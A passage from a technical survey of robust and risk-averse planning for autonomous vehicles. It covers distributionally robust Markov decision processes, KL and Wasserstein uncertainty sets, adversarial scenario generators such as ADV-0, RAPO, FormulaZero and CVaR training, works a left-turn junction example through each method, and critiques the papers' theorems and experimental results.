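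They tested the method on a simulated moon lander, a simulated running robot and a football game, but not on driving. It trained more stably than the version without groups. On the running robot, robustness to wrong beliefs improved as ξ rose to 0.2. Training became unstable at 0.25 and above, whereas the version without groups was unstable even at 0.05. In each test the researchers knew the groups and what each contained. With real drivers, someone would have to define the groups and estimate how often an inattentive driver takes each action. In the junction example, any ξ between about 0.05 and 0.68 leads to easing off, so the exact value matters less than the definition of the groups.

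### A set that depends on perception

*DRO-EDL-MPC* (Ham and Ahn, 2025) adjusts the size of the uncertainty set while the car is driving. A network called an evidential model estimates an obstacle's position and how uncertain that estimate is, given noise in the sensor data and gaps in the network's training. The set contains every bell-shaped distribution of positions that falls inside a 90 per cent confidence region, so it grows when the network is less certain. The planner then requires the average distance over the worst 10 per cent of outcomes to be safe under the worst distribution in the set.

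They tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 100 runs per method past a stationary obstacle. In the familiar condition, the obstacle was a car and the laser scanner was at the same height as in training. In the unfamiliar condition, the obstacle was a motorcycle, which the network had never trained on, and the scanner was at a different height. Each cell shows the share of runs that reached the destination and the share that collided.

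| Planner | Familiar obstacle | Unfamiliar obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts a single position estimate | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
| Averages over the worst 10% of outcomes, no set | 93%, 0% | 72%, 28% |
| Adds a set of fixed size | 29%, 0% | 65%, 2% |
| DRO-EDL-MPC | 100%, 0% | 95%, 2% |

The adaptive planner passed the familiar obstacle at an average closest distance of 5.0 and the unfamiliar one at 8.0. The planner with the fixed-size set also kept farther from the unfamiliar obstacle, at 11.4 instead of 7.7, so this behaviour was not unique to the adaptive method. The adaptive planner's clearest advantage was that it finished its runs. Ham and Ahn attribute some of the fixed-size planner's failures to a numerical approximation that left it without a feasible path, so the comparison overstates the benefit of adapting the set.

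The obstacles were stationary, so the experiment provides no evidence about how to predict drivers. Ham and Ahn leave moving obstacles to future work. The method also depends on the network's uncertainty estimates, because the set stays small when the network is confident but wrong.

### Why the threshold is a safety decision

Each of these methods has a parameter (δ, ξ or a share of the probability) that determines which behaviour the ego vehicle prepares for. At the junction, lowering δ from 0.005 to 0.0005 makes the vehicle stop instead of easing off. Setting the parameter means weighing a small inconvenience to many people against serious harm to a few, and even an accurate human model does not settle that choice.

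Probability alone is also the wrong basis for choosing which behaviours to plan against. Suppose that a child runs out from behind a parked van on one pass in 2,000, when slowing slightly would prevent a death, and that a pigeon walks into the road on one pass in 100. A planner that ignores behaviours with a probability below 0.005 would plan for the pigeon but not the child. A defensible rule has to weigh a behaviour's probability, the harm it does and how much of that harm the ego vehicle could prevent.

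Behaviour that is rare for one car can be common for a fleet. If a fleet made a million such turns a day, a behaviour just below the 0.005 threshold would occur almost 5,000 times. Engineers can measure how often real drivers leave the set, as Driggs-Campbell and colleagues did, and anyone can check their figure, but the measurement doesn't determine how often is acceptable. Fisac and colleagues assign that decision to "the designers or operators of the system", but manufacturers benefit from a faster ride and other road users bear part of the risk. A regulator that publishes its reasons has a better claim to decide, because it can hear from both.

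### Rules that fix foreseeable behaviour in advance

Some rules draw the boundary in advance, without a learned model. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, limits what each road user is assumed to do and requires the ego vehicle to be safe against everything within the limits. For a car following another, the minimum gap is

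$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}$$

where v<sub>r</sub> and v<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its highest acceleration during that time, b is the braking it can be relied on to apply, and B is the hardest braking assumed of the front car. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and reliable braking of 4. The gap is then about 40 metres if the front car might brake at 8, and about 32 metres if it might brake at only 6. The limits have the same role as δ, but they are physical quantities that outsiders can understand and test.

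The 2022 standard IEEE 2846 lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that a safety model should include, such as how hard they might brake, but doesn't set their values. UN Regulation 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems not to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and it gives numbers for some cases. If a slower car cuts in, the system must avoid it when the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and enough time remains before impact, which is about 1.2 seconds at a speed difference of 10 metres per second.

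The word "preventable" makes the requirement depend on whether the ego vehicle can prevent the harm, which a probability threshold does not consider. Regulation 157 does not cover junctions, but its principle would suit the left turn. A late turn is foreseeable, and easing off prevents most of the harm, so the ego vehicle should prepare for it. No action avoids the head-on car, so the principle, like the filter of Mei and colleagues, gives the ego vehicle little reason to prepare for it.

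Traffic law gives a narrower boundary. The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) always keeps a fallback path that is safe against every position other road users could reach, but in practice it considers only positions they could reach within the traffic rules. The guarantee holds only if those positions cover everything others might do, and limiting them to lawful behaviour leaves out the late turn.

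Fixed rules are the same for every manufacturer, but they do not adapt to the individual driver. A planner can combine them with estimates of how far to trust each driver. It would always plan against the behaviours within the fixed limits, and the estimates could only make it more cautious, by widening that set when an oncoming car behaves strangely.

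## Training against traffic models close to the learned one

A threshold discards rare behaviours and ignores how probable the remaining ones are. A designer who trusts the learned model a little more can keep all of its probabilities and allow them to be wrong by a limited amount. This is the distributionally robust approach. The uncertainty set then contains traffic models, each a probability distribution over what other road users do, and the ego vehicle minimises its average cost under the worst of them. At the left turn, the set might include a model in which 2 per cent of oncoming cars turn late instead of 1 per cent, but not one in which half of them do.

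### Robust Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action determine a probability distribution over the next state. In driving, this distribution covers the movements of everyone else on the road. A robust Markov decision process replaces the distribution with a set. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use the set

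$$\mathcal{P}_\delta(s,a) = \{\, P : D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0(\cdot \mid s,a)) \le \delta \,\}$$

which contains every distribution whose KL divergence from the nominal model is at most δ. The policy then minimises its expected cost under the worst choice from these sets. The adversary of the minimax objective is still there, but it now picks a nearby traffic model instead of a single behaviour.

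Most of the theory lets the adversary choose separately for every state and action, a condition called rectangularity. The designer can then solve the problem one step at a time, by repeatedly applying

$$V(s) \leftarrow \min_a \Big[\, c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_\delta(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}\, V(s') \Big]$$

where V(s) is the worst-case future cost from state s and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1 that makes later costs count less. Each repetition shrinks the error by at least the factor γ, so the procedure converges to a single answer. Some optimal policy also needs neither randomness nor any memory of the past.

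The drawback is that the adversary gets a fresh budget at every step. A nine-second scene simulated ten times a second has 90 steps, so a budget of 0.05 per step allows a total divergence of up to 4.5. That is enough to make an event that happens in one drive in a thousand happen in almost three in four, provided the event builds up gradually enough for the adversary to use its budget at each step. Real modelling errors tend to last, since an aggressive driver is aggressive for the whole encounter and a heavy vehicle stays heavy. Kim and Sreenath acknowledge this mismatch in their tests, which mostly fix a machine's physical properties for a whole run.

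### What each distance permits

The choice of distance determines which errors in the traffic model the policy is trained to handle. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. With a budget of d, the adversary can move probability d from harmless behaviour to the most harmful behaviour. At the left turn, the worst-case average costs are about 1.5 + 1000d for keeping speed, 2.0 + 999d for easing off and 10.4 + 390d for stopping. The ego vehicle keeps speed until d exceeds about 0.015 and then stops, and easing off never has the lowest worst-case cost. The threshold is almost the same for the adversary that takes over with probability ε, because both adversaries move a fixed share of encounters to the worst behaviour.

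KL divergence depends on ratios of probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0) = \sum_b P(b)\, \ln \frac{P(b)}{P_0(b)}$$

The KL divergence of P from P<sub>0</sub> is infinite if P allows something that P<sub>0</sub> rules out, so a KL set can make known behaviours more common but cannot add new ones. A budget of 0.028 lets late turns rise from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent, or head-on cars from 0.1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. At this budget the ego vehicle switches from keeping speed to stopping, again without easing off in between. Putting a head-on car in every encounter requires a budget of ln 1000, about 6.9, and any budget at least that large gives the minimax answer.

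KL sets limit increases in tiny probabilities less than their dependence on probability ratios suggests. With the same budget of 0.028, the adversary could raise a hazard's probability from one in a million under the model to about one in 260. The hazard's contribution to the divergence is its new probability times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old, so a tiny probability can be multiplied thousands of times within a small budget.

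Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move and how far, using a distance between behaviours that the designer chooses, such as the average gap in metres between two paths. The set can then include paths that no log contains, as long as they lie near recorded ones. For example, it could include a turn half a metre closer than any in the data, which a KL set would exclude if the model gave that turn zero probability.

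At the left turn, the adversary moves probability to the path that adds the most cost per unit of distance. If the ego vehicle keeps its speed, a head-on car adds 1000 to the cost and a late turn adds 50. Easing off becomes the best action for some budgets only if the distance from waiting to the head-on path is more than about 21 times the distance from waiting to the late turn. Both paths cross the ego lane, so their distances from waiting would probably not differ that much under an ordinary measure in metres.

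### An adversary that pays to depart from the learned model

Instead of giving the adversary a fixed budget, the designer can charge it a price τ for each unit of KL divergence. For a given ego action, let C(b) be the ego vehicle's cost when the other car takes behaviour b. The adversary solves

$$\max_P\ \sum_b P(b)\,C(b)\ -\ \tau \sum_b P(b) \ln \frac{P(b)}{P_0(b)}$$

subject to its probabilities adding up to 1. Adding a multiplier λ for that condition and setting the derivative with respect to P(b) to zero gives

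$$C(b) - \tau \ln \frac{P(b)}{P_0(b)} - \tau - \lambda = 0$$

The last two terms are the same for every behaviour. Solving for P(b) therefore gives

$$P^*(b) = \frac{P_0(b)\, \exp(C(b)/\tau)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\!\left[\exp(C/\tau)\right]$$

This is the rule that Nakanishi and colleagues' attacker follows, with Z rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

To find the cost that the policy faces, note that ln(P\*/P<sub>0</sub>) equals C/τ − ln Z. The adversary's payment is τ times the average of this quantity under P\*, which is its average cost minus τ ln Z. Subtracting the payment from the average cost leaves only τ ln Z, so the policy chooses its action to minimise

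$$\tau \ln \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\!\left[\exp(C/\tau)\right]$$

The formula no longer includes the adversary and is also a standard measure of risk. Its value approaches the ordinary average cost as τ grows and the highest cost among behaviours with nonzero probability as τ shrinks.

The derivation also gives a guarantee. Since P\* is the adversary's best choice, no other traffic model P can give it more, and therefore

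$$\mathbb{E}_P[C]\ \le\ \tau \ln \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\!\left[\exp(C/\tau)\right] + \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

The bound holds even when P is far from the learned model, but it weakens as the divergence grows. For example, suppose head-on cars are three times as common as the model estimates. The divergence is then about 0.0013, so at τ = 500 the average cost of keeping speed cannot exceed 3.7 + 0.65, or about 4.4. The true average is 3.5.

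### The left turn with a KL penalty

The next table gives the penalised cost of each action, and how often the adversary comes head-on if the ego vehicle keeps its speed.

| Temperature τ | Keep speed | Ease off | Stop | Lowest cost | Head-on cars if the ego vehicle keeps speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (average cost) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 10.4 | Keep speed | 0.1% |
| 1000 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 10.5 | Keep speed | 0.27% |
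| 500 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 10.6 | Keep speed | 0.73% |
| 200 | 28.0 | 28.4 | 11.2 | Stop | 12.9% |
| 20, head-on removed | 2.1 | 1.0 | 10.0 | Ease off | none |

With the head-on car in the model, keeping speed has the lowest penalised cost when the temperature τ is above about 270, stopping has the lowest below that, and easing off never does. As τ falls, the exponential raises the weight of a cost of 1000 much faster than that of a cost of 50, so the late turn has almost no influence by the time the head-on car affects the choice. At τ = 200, the head-on car accounts for nearly all of the penalised cost of keeping speed.

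If the designer removes the head-on car from the model and gives its probability to waiting, a late turn has a probability of 0.01. Easing off then has the lowest cost at any temperature below about 39. So even with learned probabilities, the designer still has to decide whether the head-on car belongs in the model.

A penalty and a budget also treat the actions differently. Under a budget of δ, the worst-case average cost of an action is

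$$\min_{\tau > 0}\ \Big\{ \tau \ln \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\!\left[\exp(C/\tau)\right] + \tau\delta \Big\}$$

so each action has its own temperature. With a budget of 0.028, the temperature is about 360 if the ego vehicle keeps its speed and about 140 if it stops, and the adversary comes head-on in about 1.5 per cent of encounters in both cases. Under a fixed price of τ = 200, it comes head-on in 12.9 per cent of encounters if the ego vehicle keeps its speed but only 0.7 per cent if it stops, because it has less to gain. A budget also keeps its meaning when the designer doubles every cost, whereas a temperature has to double too.

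### ADV-0's search for bad paths

ADV-0 applies the exponential reweighting to whole paths of one opponent car. It starts from DenseTNT, the forecasting network that CAT also uses, as a stand-in for P<sub>0</sub>. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* derives the formula above, with the ego vehicle's negated return as the cost.

Computing Z over every possible path is intractable, so ADV-0, like CAT, compares 32 candidate paths with the ego vehicle's last five drives through the scene. It estimates the return for each candidate from geometry alone, adding credit for each metre of progress and 10 points for arriving, and subtracting 10 for a collision or for leaving the road. It then draws one candidate with probability proportional to exp(−return/τ), where the temperature τ is 0.1.

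CAT multiplies a path's chance of collision by its probability under the network, but ADV-0's selection formula omits that probability. The formula is still right if the network supplies paths in proportion to their probability, because common paths then make up more of the 32 candidates. However, ADV-0's settings discard candidates that are too close together, which suggests that the list consists of distinct paths. If so, a rare path on the list would count as much as a common one, and the selection would follow the learned model less closely than the theory assumes.

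The second part of the method retrains the network to propose dangerous paths more often. ADV-0 pairs candidates from the same scene and marks the one with the lower estimated return as preferred. It keeps a pair only if their returns differ by more than 5 points and the paths lie more than 2 metres apart. Direct preference optimisation then raises the preferred path's probability, measured against a frozen copy of the original network. The unknown Z is the same for both paths, so it cancels. Mei and colleagues use this technique for the opposite purpose, favouring paths that an expert driver survives.

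The proof that this training reproduces the reweighted distribution assumes that preferences are sometimes wrong, but less often when the gap in returns is larger. ADV-0 instead always prefers the path with the lower estimated return, so the match is only approximate. It repeats the retraining after every five updates of the ego policy, because a policy that has learned to handle one attack will have weak points elsewhere.

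Retraining moves the adversary towards rarer situations. The share of its scenes with a critically short time to collision rose from 54 to 69 per cent, and the share that fell in unusual groups of paths rose from 14 to 25 per cent.

### Whether ADV-0's game is zero-sum

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* calls the contest between the driving policy and the adversary a zero-sum Markov game. That is true of the idealised game in its proofs, but in the implemented training only the adversary's score includes the KL penalty, so the two scores sum to minus the penalty rather than to zero. The penalty lowers the adversary's score for taking a head-on path because human drivers rarely take one. It therefore partly substitutes for the other driver's own interests, which the designer does not have to specify.

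The adversary is still rewarded for anything that lowers the ego vehicle's return, so the nuisance problem of zero-sum training remains. In one test, ADV-0's attacks caused crashes in 51 per cent of scenes and other failures, such as leaving the road or stalling, in 21 per cent. An adversary rewarded only for collisions caused crashes in 57 per cent and other failures in 8 per cent. Some of those other failures are real mistakes that a collision-only adversary would miss, but the ego vehicle also spends training time on drivers who merely obstruct it.

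### How policies trained with ADV-0 drive

The next table breaks down ADV-0's lead over CAT and log replay by type of test traffic. Each crash rate is an average over six learning algorithms, with five training runs each, on 100 scenes that no policy had trained on. SAGE is a separate generator that no policy trained against.

| Test traffic | ADV-0 | ADV-0 without retraining the network | CAT | Log replay |
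|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged | 15.9% | 16.7% | 18.3% | 20.9% |
| ADV-0's attacks | 28.9% | 31.7% | 33.2% | 37.4% |
| CAT's attacks | 27.1% | 29.9% | 31.3% | 36.8% |
| SAGE's attacks | 26.3% | 27.0% | 30.7% | 33.9% |
| Hand-written attacks | 21.7% | 23.9% | 26.1% | 31.0% |
| Average | 24.0% | 25.8% | 27.9% | 32.0% |

ADV-0 has the lowest crash rate in every row, and its policies also completed more of their routes on average (71.0 per cent, against 67.6 for CAT and 64.4 for log replay). About half of the gain over CAT comes from choosing attacks by return instead of by collision, and the rest from retraining the network. The individual gaps are small, though. In logged traffic, ADV-0's crash rate is 2.4 points below CAT's, while a typical algorithm's rate varied by 2 to 3 points between training runs. The ranking also changed with the algorithm. With TD3, ADV-0 without retraining crashed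 in 31.4 per cent of scenes, against 28.1 for CAT.

A further test with TD3 gives the best evidence that the adversary should keep adapting. The preference pairs were built once, against the untrained policy, and the adversary's network was then left fixed. The resulting policy crashed in 37.8 per cent of scenes, compared with 34.4 per cent for log replay and 25.5 per cent for the policy trained against the continually updated adversary. With the updates, training takes 5.9 hours, compared with 4.0 for CAT.

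They also took 500 scenes from the Waymo data and picked out those with real danger or rare movement, at most about a fifth of the total. The selected scenes included times to collision below 0.4 seconds, two road users passing through the same spot within a second of each other, hard braking, or unusual paths. The next table gives results when the surrounding cars react to the ego vehicle.

| Training method | Average shortest time to collision | Drives with a near miss | Share of time in which only very hard braking would avoid a crash |
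|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 0.99 s | 63.5% | 33.7% |
| CAT | 0.83 s | 83.0% | 44.8% |
| Hand-written attacks | 0.86 s | 74.5% | 48.8% |
| Log replay | 0.59 s | 89.5% | 69.7% |

These tests are better evidence about real traffic than tests against generated attacks, because people drove the dangerous paths. However, the reported measures omit the crash rate, and a near miss counts only if the drive did not end in a collision, so a policy could lower its near-miss figure by crashing. The other two measures make this unlikely for ADV-0. The test scenes also come from the same dataset as the training scenes, so they test kinds of rare events already in that dataset.

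### The best temperature

The temperature experiments covered values from almost zero to 5, and 0.1 gave the best policies. Near zero, the opponent always picks the worst candidate, and *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* suggests that this overwhelms the policy early in training. At 5, the choice is close to random, and many attacks do not expose a weakness.

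At its best temperature, 0.1, ADV-0 is nearly a worst-case adversary over 32 plausible paths. By the formula, it is exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely to choose a path that lowers the return by 1 point more than another, and a collision alone lowers the return by 10 points. Randomness therefore matters only between paths whose returns differ by a few tenths of a point.

The effect of the temperature also depends on the reward scale. A temperature of 0.1 with a collision penalty of 10 gives the same penalty-to-temperature ratio as a temperature of 10 with a head-on penalty of 1000. At that ratio, the adversary in the left-turn example comes head-on almost every time, even with the original probabilities included, and the ego vehicle stops. ADV-0 avoids this only when the head-on path is not among the candidates.

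### What ADV-0's theorem guarantees

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also offers a theorem that connects training to performance on real roads. Let J be the expected return of the policy π, G<sub>adv</sub> the adversary's distribution of paths, and G<sub>ref</sub> the original network's. The theorem gives

$$J(\pi, \text{real})\ \ge\ J(\pi, \text{adversarial})\ -\ \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G_{\text{adv}} \,\|\, G_{\text{ref}})\right]}$$

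where V<sub>max</sub> is the largest value that the return can take. A policy that earns a high return against the adversary should then also do well on the road, less a penalty that grows with the adversary's distance from the learned model.

The proof expresses the difference in value between two environments as a sum, over time steps, of differences in the expected value of the next state. Each of those differences is at most 2V<sub>max</sub> times the total variation distance between the two path distributions, and Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance in terms of KL divergence. Adding up the discounted steps gives the factor 1/(1 − γ).

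The appendix compares the adversary with the real world by assuming that the original network closely reproduces real traffic, and it includes no term for the network's errors. With no adversary, G<sub>adv</sub> equals G<sub>ref</sub>, the penalty is zero, and the theorem reduces to the claim that the policy does as well on the road as in the learned model. If the learned model were that accurate, the designer should simply train in it. A policy's return in the learned model is never below the theorem's lower bound for it, whatever the adversary, so maximising the bound with an adversary cannot beat ordinary training.

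A remark after the proof broadens "real" to mean any traffic within a limited distance of the learned model. The proof would then need a second penalty, for the distance between real traffic and the model, which it does not contain. The appendix does describe the assumption as strong.

The penalty is also too large to be useful. ADV-0's algorithms use a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the coefficient of the square root about 140 × V<sub>max</sub>. The penalty therefore exceeds V<sub>max</sub> once the KL divergence passes 1/140², or about 5.1 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. Beyond that point, the theorem guarantees nothing if returns cannot be negative. If returns can fall as low as −V<sub>max</sub>, it guarantees nothing beyond about 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. At the left turn, an adversary would reach the lower threshold by raising the frequency of late turns from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent. The same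 coefficient weakens a companion theorem about crash costs.

ADV-0's adversary goes much further than that. Its appendix reports a "KL drift" of 0.27 after two million training steps, without explaining the measurement. If this is the divergence in the theorem, the penalty is about 73 times the largest possible return.

A more direct argument gives a tighter bound. ADV-0 draws the opponent's path once per drive, so the expected return is an average over paths, and changing their distribution can shift that average by at most 2V<sub>max</sub> times the total variation distance. This removes the sum over time steps, which makes the penalty 99 times smaller. The penalty reaches V<sub>max</sub> at a divergence of 0.5 instead of 5.1 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. At a divergence of 0.27, it would still be about 73 per cent of V<sub>max</sub>.

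The better bound still assumes that the learned model matches real traffic, so it gives no reason to use an adversary. The inequality for the KL-penalised cost does, because its extra term measures how far real traffic departs from the model, not how far the adversary does. To use this inequality, the designer would need an upper limit on real traffic's departure and the exact penalised cost. ADV-0 estimates that cost from 32 candidates, so its empirical results support the method much better than either theorem does.

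### Estimating the worst model from samples

Kim and Sreenath criticise methods that try a finite set of candidate models, because the worst model may lie between the candidates. Their method, RAPO, uses the single-temperature formula for a KL budget instead of searching for bad behaviour. It trains a network to predict the right temperature in each situation, which avoids solving for it at every step.

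Taking the worst of m sampled outcomes cannot approximate a KL set in general. If each sample has probability 1/m, putting all the weight on one of them gives a KL divergence of ln m, which is about 3.5 for 32 samples. Unless the set's radius is at least that large, training on the worst sample is more pessimistic than the set allows.

However, the exponential average has its own sampling problem. At τ = 200, nearly all of the penalised cost of keeping speed comes from the head-on car, but 97 per cent of batches of 32 behaviours drawn from the nominal model contain no head-on car. An estimate from such a batch would lead the ego vehicle to keep its speed, whereas the exact formula would lead it to stop. RAPO removes the gaps between candidate models but still depends on rare events appearing in the samples.

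RAPO also covers errors that last for a whole run. It uses simulators with different physical properties and weights each in proportion to its prior weight times exp(−βh), where h is the policy's estimated value in that simulator. A larger β puts more weight on the harder simulators, and a second KL budget sets β. This resembles the driver groups of Xu, Huang and colleagues in that the adversary can make a difficult simulator more common but cannot change what happens inside it.

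The tests involved a two-legged walking robot and a quadrotor carrying a load on a cable, not driving. In the quadrotor test, the load was 0.5 kilograms and the cable was one metre long, both twice the largest values in training, and the random disturbances were up to twice as strong.

| Training method | Tracking error, familiar conditions | Tracking error, harder conditions | Crashes, harder conditions |
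|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard algorithm | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with randomly varied simulators | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt, which trains on the worst simulators | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| Pinto and colleagues' procedure | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

RAPO gained robustness with almost no loss in familiar conditions, whereas the policies trained against the strongest opponents or the worst simulators became less accurate there. The errors count only flights that did not crash, which makes the methods that crashed often look more accurate. Kim and Sreenath say the crash rates come from 20 flights, but 20 flights cannot produce rates of 12 or 16 per cent. If RAPO flew 20 times without crashing, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. On the walking robot, removing either the temperature network or the simulator weights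 reduced robustness, and removing both caused the largest drop under unfamiliar conditions.

### Updating the set during a race

ADV-0 and RAPO fix their uncertainty sets before deployment. *FormulaZero* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) changes the set while the car is driving. It addresses racing, where crashing and excessive caution both lose the race and opponents keep their strategies secret.

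Sinha and colleagues first build a library of opponents without recorded races. A search program varies how heavily a simulated car weighs factors such as sharp curvature or low acceleration, then races the car against a copy of itself and scores it by lap time. The program runs many searches at once at different temperatures. Hot searches accept slow cars and explore widely, while cold ones keep only fast cars. The program also swaps settings between the searches. The researchers then pick a varied set of fast drivers from the coldest group.

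During the race, the car maintains a belief w, which gives a probability w<sub>i</sub> to each opponent i in the library. It plans against the worst belief q that satisfies

$$\sum_i w_i \left[ \left(\frac{q_i}{w_i}\right)^2 - 1 \right] \le \rho$$

The left side is the chi-squared divergence, which, like KL divergence, depends on ratios of probabilities. The car samples possible goals, computes the robust cost of reaching each, and drives towards the goal with the lowest cost. At ρ = 0 the method is the same as planning on expected cost. Sinha and colleagues present it as a way to adjust short-term plans to uncertainty, not as a worst-case guarantee.

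The two driver groups from the left-turn example can serve as a small library, with 95 per cent of drivers attentive and 5 per cent inattentive. Any ρ between about 0.06 and 9.6 leads the ego vehicle to ease off, even though the inattentive drivers include the head-on car. At ρ = 0.1, the worst belief raises the share of inattentive drivers from 5 to about 12 per cent. If observing the oncoming driver has raised the estimated probability that they are attentive to 99 per cent, the same ρ allows an inattentive share of only about 4 per cent, and the ego vehicle keeps its speed.

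The set shrinks as evidence accumulates, so the policy can start out cautious with an unfamiliar driver without staying cautious for the whole encounter. Sinha and colleagues ran the method on real autonomous cars at scaled speeds comparable to Formula One. But their library came from cars competing for fast laps, so it contains no driver who is asleep or has not seen the other car, and any belief over the library gives such drivers zero probability.

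## Training on the worst few per cent of outcomes

A designer can also keep the learned traffic model as it is and change how much each outcome counts in training. Training on conditional value at risk (CVaR) counts only the worst few per cent of outcomes.

### Value at risk and CVaR

Value at risk (VaR) marks where those worst outcomes begin. For a cost C and a level α, it is the lowest threshold that the cost exceeds with a probability of at most α:

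$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{\, c : P(C > c) \le \alpha \,\}$$

If the ego vehicle keeps its speed at the left turn, its cost is above 0 in 1.1 per cent of encounters and above 50 in 0.1 per cent. Its VaR is therefore 0 at a level of 10 per cent and 50 at a level of 1 per cent. Neither figure would change if a head-on crash had a cost of a million instead of 1000, because VaR does not depend on how far costs exceed the threshold.

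CVaR is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes, so it depends on how severe they are. Suppose the ego vehicle eases off and α is 10 per cent. The worst tenth of encounters consists of the head-on cars (0.1 per cent of all encounters), the late turns (1 per cent) and enough uneventful encounters to fill the remaining 8.9 per cent. The CVaR is (0.001 × 1000 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.089 × 1) / 0.1, or about 11.1.

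| Level α | Keep speed | Ease off | Stop | Lowest CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (average cost) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 10.4 | Keep speed |
| 25% | 6.0 | 5.0 | 11.6 | Ease off |
| 10% | 15.0 | 11.1 | 13.9 | Ease off |
| 5% | 30.0 | 21.2 | 17.8 | Stop |
| 1% | 145 | 102 | 49 | Stop |

Easing off has the lowest CVaR for any α between about 6.9 and 49 per cent, even though the head-on car is still in the model. It was never the best action under a KL budget, a KL penalty or an adversary that takes over with probability ε, because each of these puts most of the extra weight on the head-on car. CVaR acts like an adversary that can multiply a behaviour's weight by at most 1/α. At α = 10 per cent, it multiplies the weights of both the late turn and the head-on car by ten, so the late turn still has ten times the weight of the head-on car.

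The best policy still depends heavily on α. At 5 per cent, a conventional level, the ego vehicle stops for every oncoming car. If both hazards were a thousand times rarer, which is closer to real traffic, easing off would be best only for α between about 0.007 and 0.049 per cent. At 1 per cent, the ego vehicle would keep its speed. A designer therefore needs a rough idea of how often the hazards occur to choose a sensible level.

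To train a policy on CVaR, researchers use a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, give it for returns. For costs it becomes

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\eta}\ \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)_+\big] \Big\}$$

where (x)<sub>+</sub> is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The best η is the VaR. For stopping at α = 10 per cent, η is 10, and only the head-on crash costs more than that, by 390. The formula gives 10 + (0.001 × 390) / 0.1 = 13.9, as in the table. Its advantage is that the designer doesn't need to know in advance where the tail begins, since an optimiser can adjust η and the policy together.

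The formula also avoids an error in a common shorthand, which defines CVaR as the average of all costs at or beyond the VaR. The two definitions agree when costs vary smoothly, but not at the left turn. There the 10 per cent VaR of keeping speed is 0, so the shorthand averages every cost and gives the ordinary average, 1.5. Papers also differ in which end they count the level from. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.9 for the worst 10 per cent.

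### Learning from the worst drives only

The most direct way to train on CVaR is to simulate a batch of drives, keep the worst fraction α and adjust the policy to lower their cost. At α = 1 per cent, a batch of 1,000 drives leaves ten to learn from. For hazards a thousand times rarer than those in the example, a suitable α is 0.01 per cent, and a batch would need a million drives to leave 100.

Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a second problem, which they call blindness to success. One of their tests is a maze with two routes to a target, a short one past a guard who may impose a penalty and a long one that is safe. The long route has the lower CVaR at α = 5 per cent, but a policy trained on its worst runs learns to stay where it is. Runs along the long route go well, so they are never among the worst 5 per cent and training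 never uses them.

The same thing can happen at the left turn. Suppose α is 10 per cent and the policy currently stops for every oncoming car, with a CVaR of 13.9. If it starts to ease off in some encounters, nearly all of those cost 1 and stay out of the worst tenth, which is full of stops that cost 10. The only easing-off encounters in the worst tenth are head-on crashes, which cost 1000 instead of the 400 they would have cost after a stop. In the training data, easing off therefore appears only to make things worse. The CVaR rises to about 19.3 by the time the policy eases off in 90 per cent of encounters, then falls towards 11.1 as it eases off in the rest. An optimiser that improves the policy in small steps will never get past that rise, so the policy keeps stopping.

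Greenberg and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a barrier is unavoidable for standard methods. Their method, CeSoR, makes two changes. The first, soft risk, starts by training on all drives, good and bad, and gradually narrows to the worst ones. At the left turn, this would move the policy off "stop" at once, because easing off has a much lower average cost. Average-cost training would then move it towards keeping speed. The way back to easing off also has a barrier, but a small one, from 15.0 to about 15.5, and a policy that still eases off in a tenth of encounters is already past it.

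CeSoR's second change is to learn which conditions are hardest and simulate them more often. It does this with the cross-entropy method, a search technique that repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the cases that scored worst. The batch then contains many difficult situations, including some that the policy handled well, so the policy can learn what good driving looks like in them. At the junction, the simulator would produce more late turns and head-on cars, and the batch would include encounters that ended well along with the crashes.

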